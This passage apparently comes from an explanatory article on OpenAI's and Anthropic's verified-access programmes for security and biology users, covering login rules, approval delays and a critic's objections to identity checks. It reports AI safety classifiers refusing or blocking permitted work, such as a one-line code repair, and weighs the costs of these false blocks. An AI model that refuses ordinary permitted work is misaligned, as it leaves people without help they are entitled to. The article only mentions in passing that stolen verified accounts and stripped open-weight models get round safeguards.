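An attacker who steals a verified account also gets its looser safeguards, so both companies are requiring stronger logins. OpenAI's individual users need a physical security key, in addition to the government ID check that Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes. From 15 December, Anthropic's Defense Access will require phishing-resistant logins and stop accepting long-lived API keys.

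Approval doesn't remove every false block, and Anthropic tells approved users to expect some refusals of permitted work. OpenAI keeps its ordinary safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for Blue users, so an individual who passes every check gets no benefit on those two models. Anthropic's Defense Access, by contrast, includes the company's restricted Mythos models.

Mistakes in the checks can be hard to correct. In August, OpenAI removed some individuals' access because of an error in its verification process and asked them to reapply, with no guarantee of success. At the time, it allowed no retries or appeals after a failed check. OpenAI now lets some applicants try again, but its support staff still can't override a decision. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days.

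Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes the share of applicants it approves. CyberScoop reports that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that secure critical software, began with about 50 partners and then added about 150. OpenAI said in April that it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Without the number of applicants, these figures can't show how hard it is for an honest defender to get in.

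Biologists have fewer options. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that Anthropic promised to let vetted researchers do the work that Fable 5 still blocks. Anthropic has since enrolled the first participants in a life-science programme it is setting up with the US government. But IntuitionLabs describes the programme as invitation-only, and approval for cybersecurity leaves the biology safeguards unchanged.

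### Whether defenders should have to prove who they are

In November 2026, Õunapuu objected to the identity check and the wait. He also objected that defenders have to give up control of their data with no promise of approval, while criminals use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. He compared AI with a kitchen knife, which people can buy without showing a passport.

He was too harsh on some details. Organisations that already have a data-retention exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can keep it in the programme, but everyone else must accept retention. An outside company, Persona, holds the ID images, and Anthropic doesn't copy them to its own systems, though it can view them when necessary. He was right about the delay. Anthropic once had a target of two business days, gave it as seven in October, and now aims for two days for Defense Access.

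If the classifier blocked his one-line repair, which Anthropic's rules appear to allow for everyone, the remedy was a better classifier rather than an identity check. His other complaint is harder to resolve because he wanted to know whether attackers could adapt published exploits to his own services, and that kind of testing does fall under Defense Access.

Applying makes sense mainly for people who are blocked often. If an application takes an hour and each false block wastes five minutes, an engineer who is blocked five times a week recovers the time in less than three weeks. A developer who is blocked once a month needs a year, and will probably use another model instead. Two days is also too long to wait during a break-in, so organisations that might need access, as Hugging Face did in July, should apply beforehand.

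The main reply to Õunapuu is that criminals can't get everything elsewhere. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that restricting the company's strongest models gave defenders time to fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. OpenAI accepts part of Õunapuu's premise, that criminal groups will use whatever tools exist, but concludes that developers should equip trusted defenders quickly rather than limit access to a few partners.

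Like the case for overcaution, this reply is strong only when attackers can't download a comparable model. An open-weight model was enough for Õunapuu's repair, so asking him for a passport didn't stop criminals from getting the same help. The lead over open models can also be short. One took about five months to match Mythos Preview at building exploits. An identity check that was reasonable in April may have protected much less by September, so as open models improve, developers should review which tasks require one.

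Anthropic also gives defenders some of the benefits of Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. Since August, customers on its Enterprise plans have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 through a tool called Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but can't ask Mythos to write an exploit. An attacker could still learn from a list of flaws in stolen code, though this is much less useful than direct access. A lone developer like Õunapuu, without an Enterprise plan, would still have to apply or go elsewhere.
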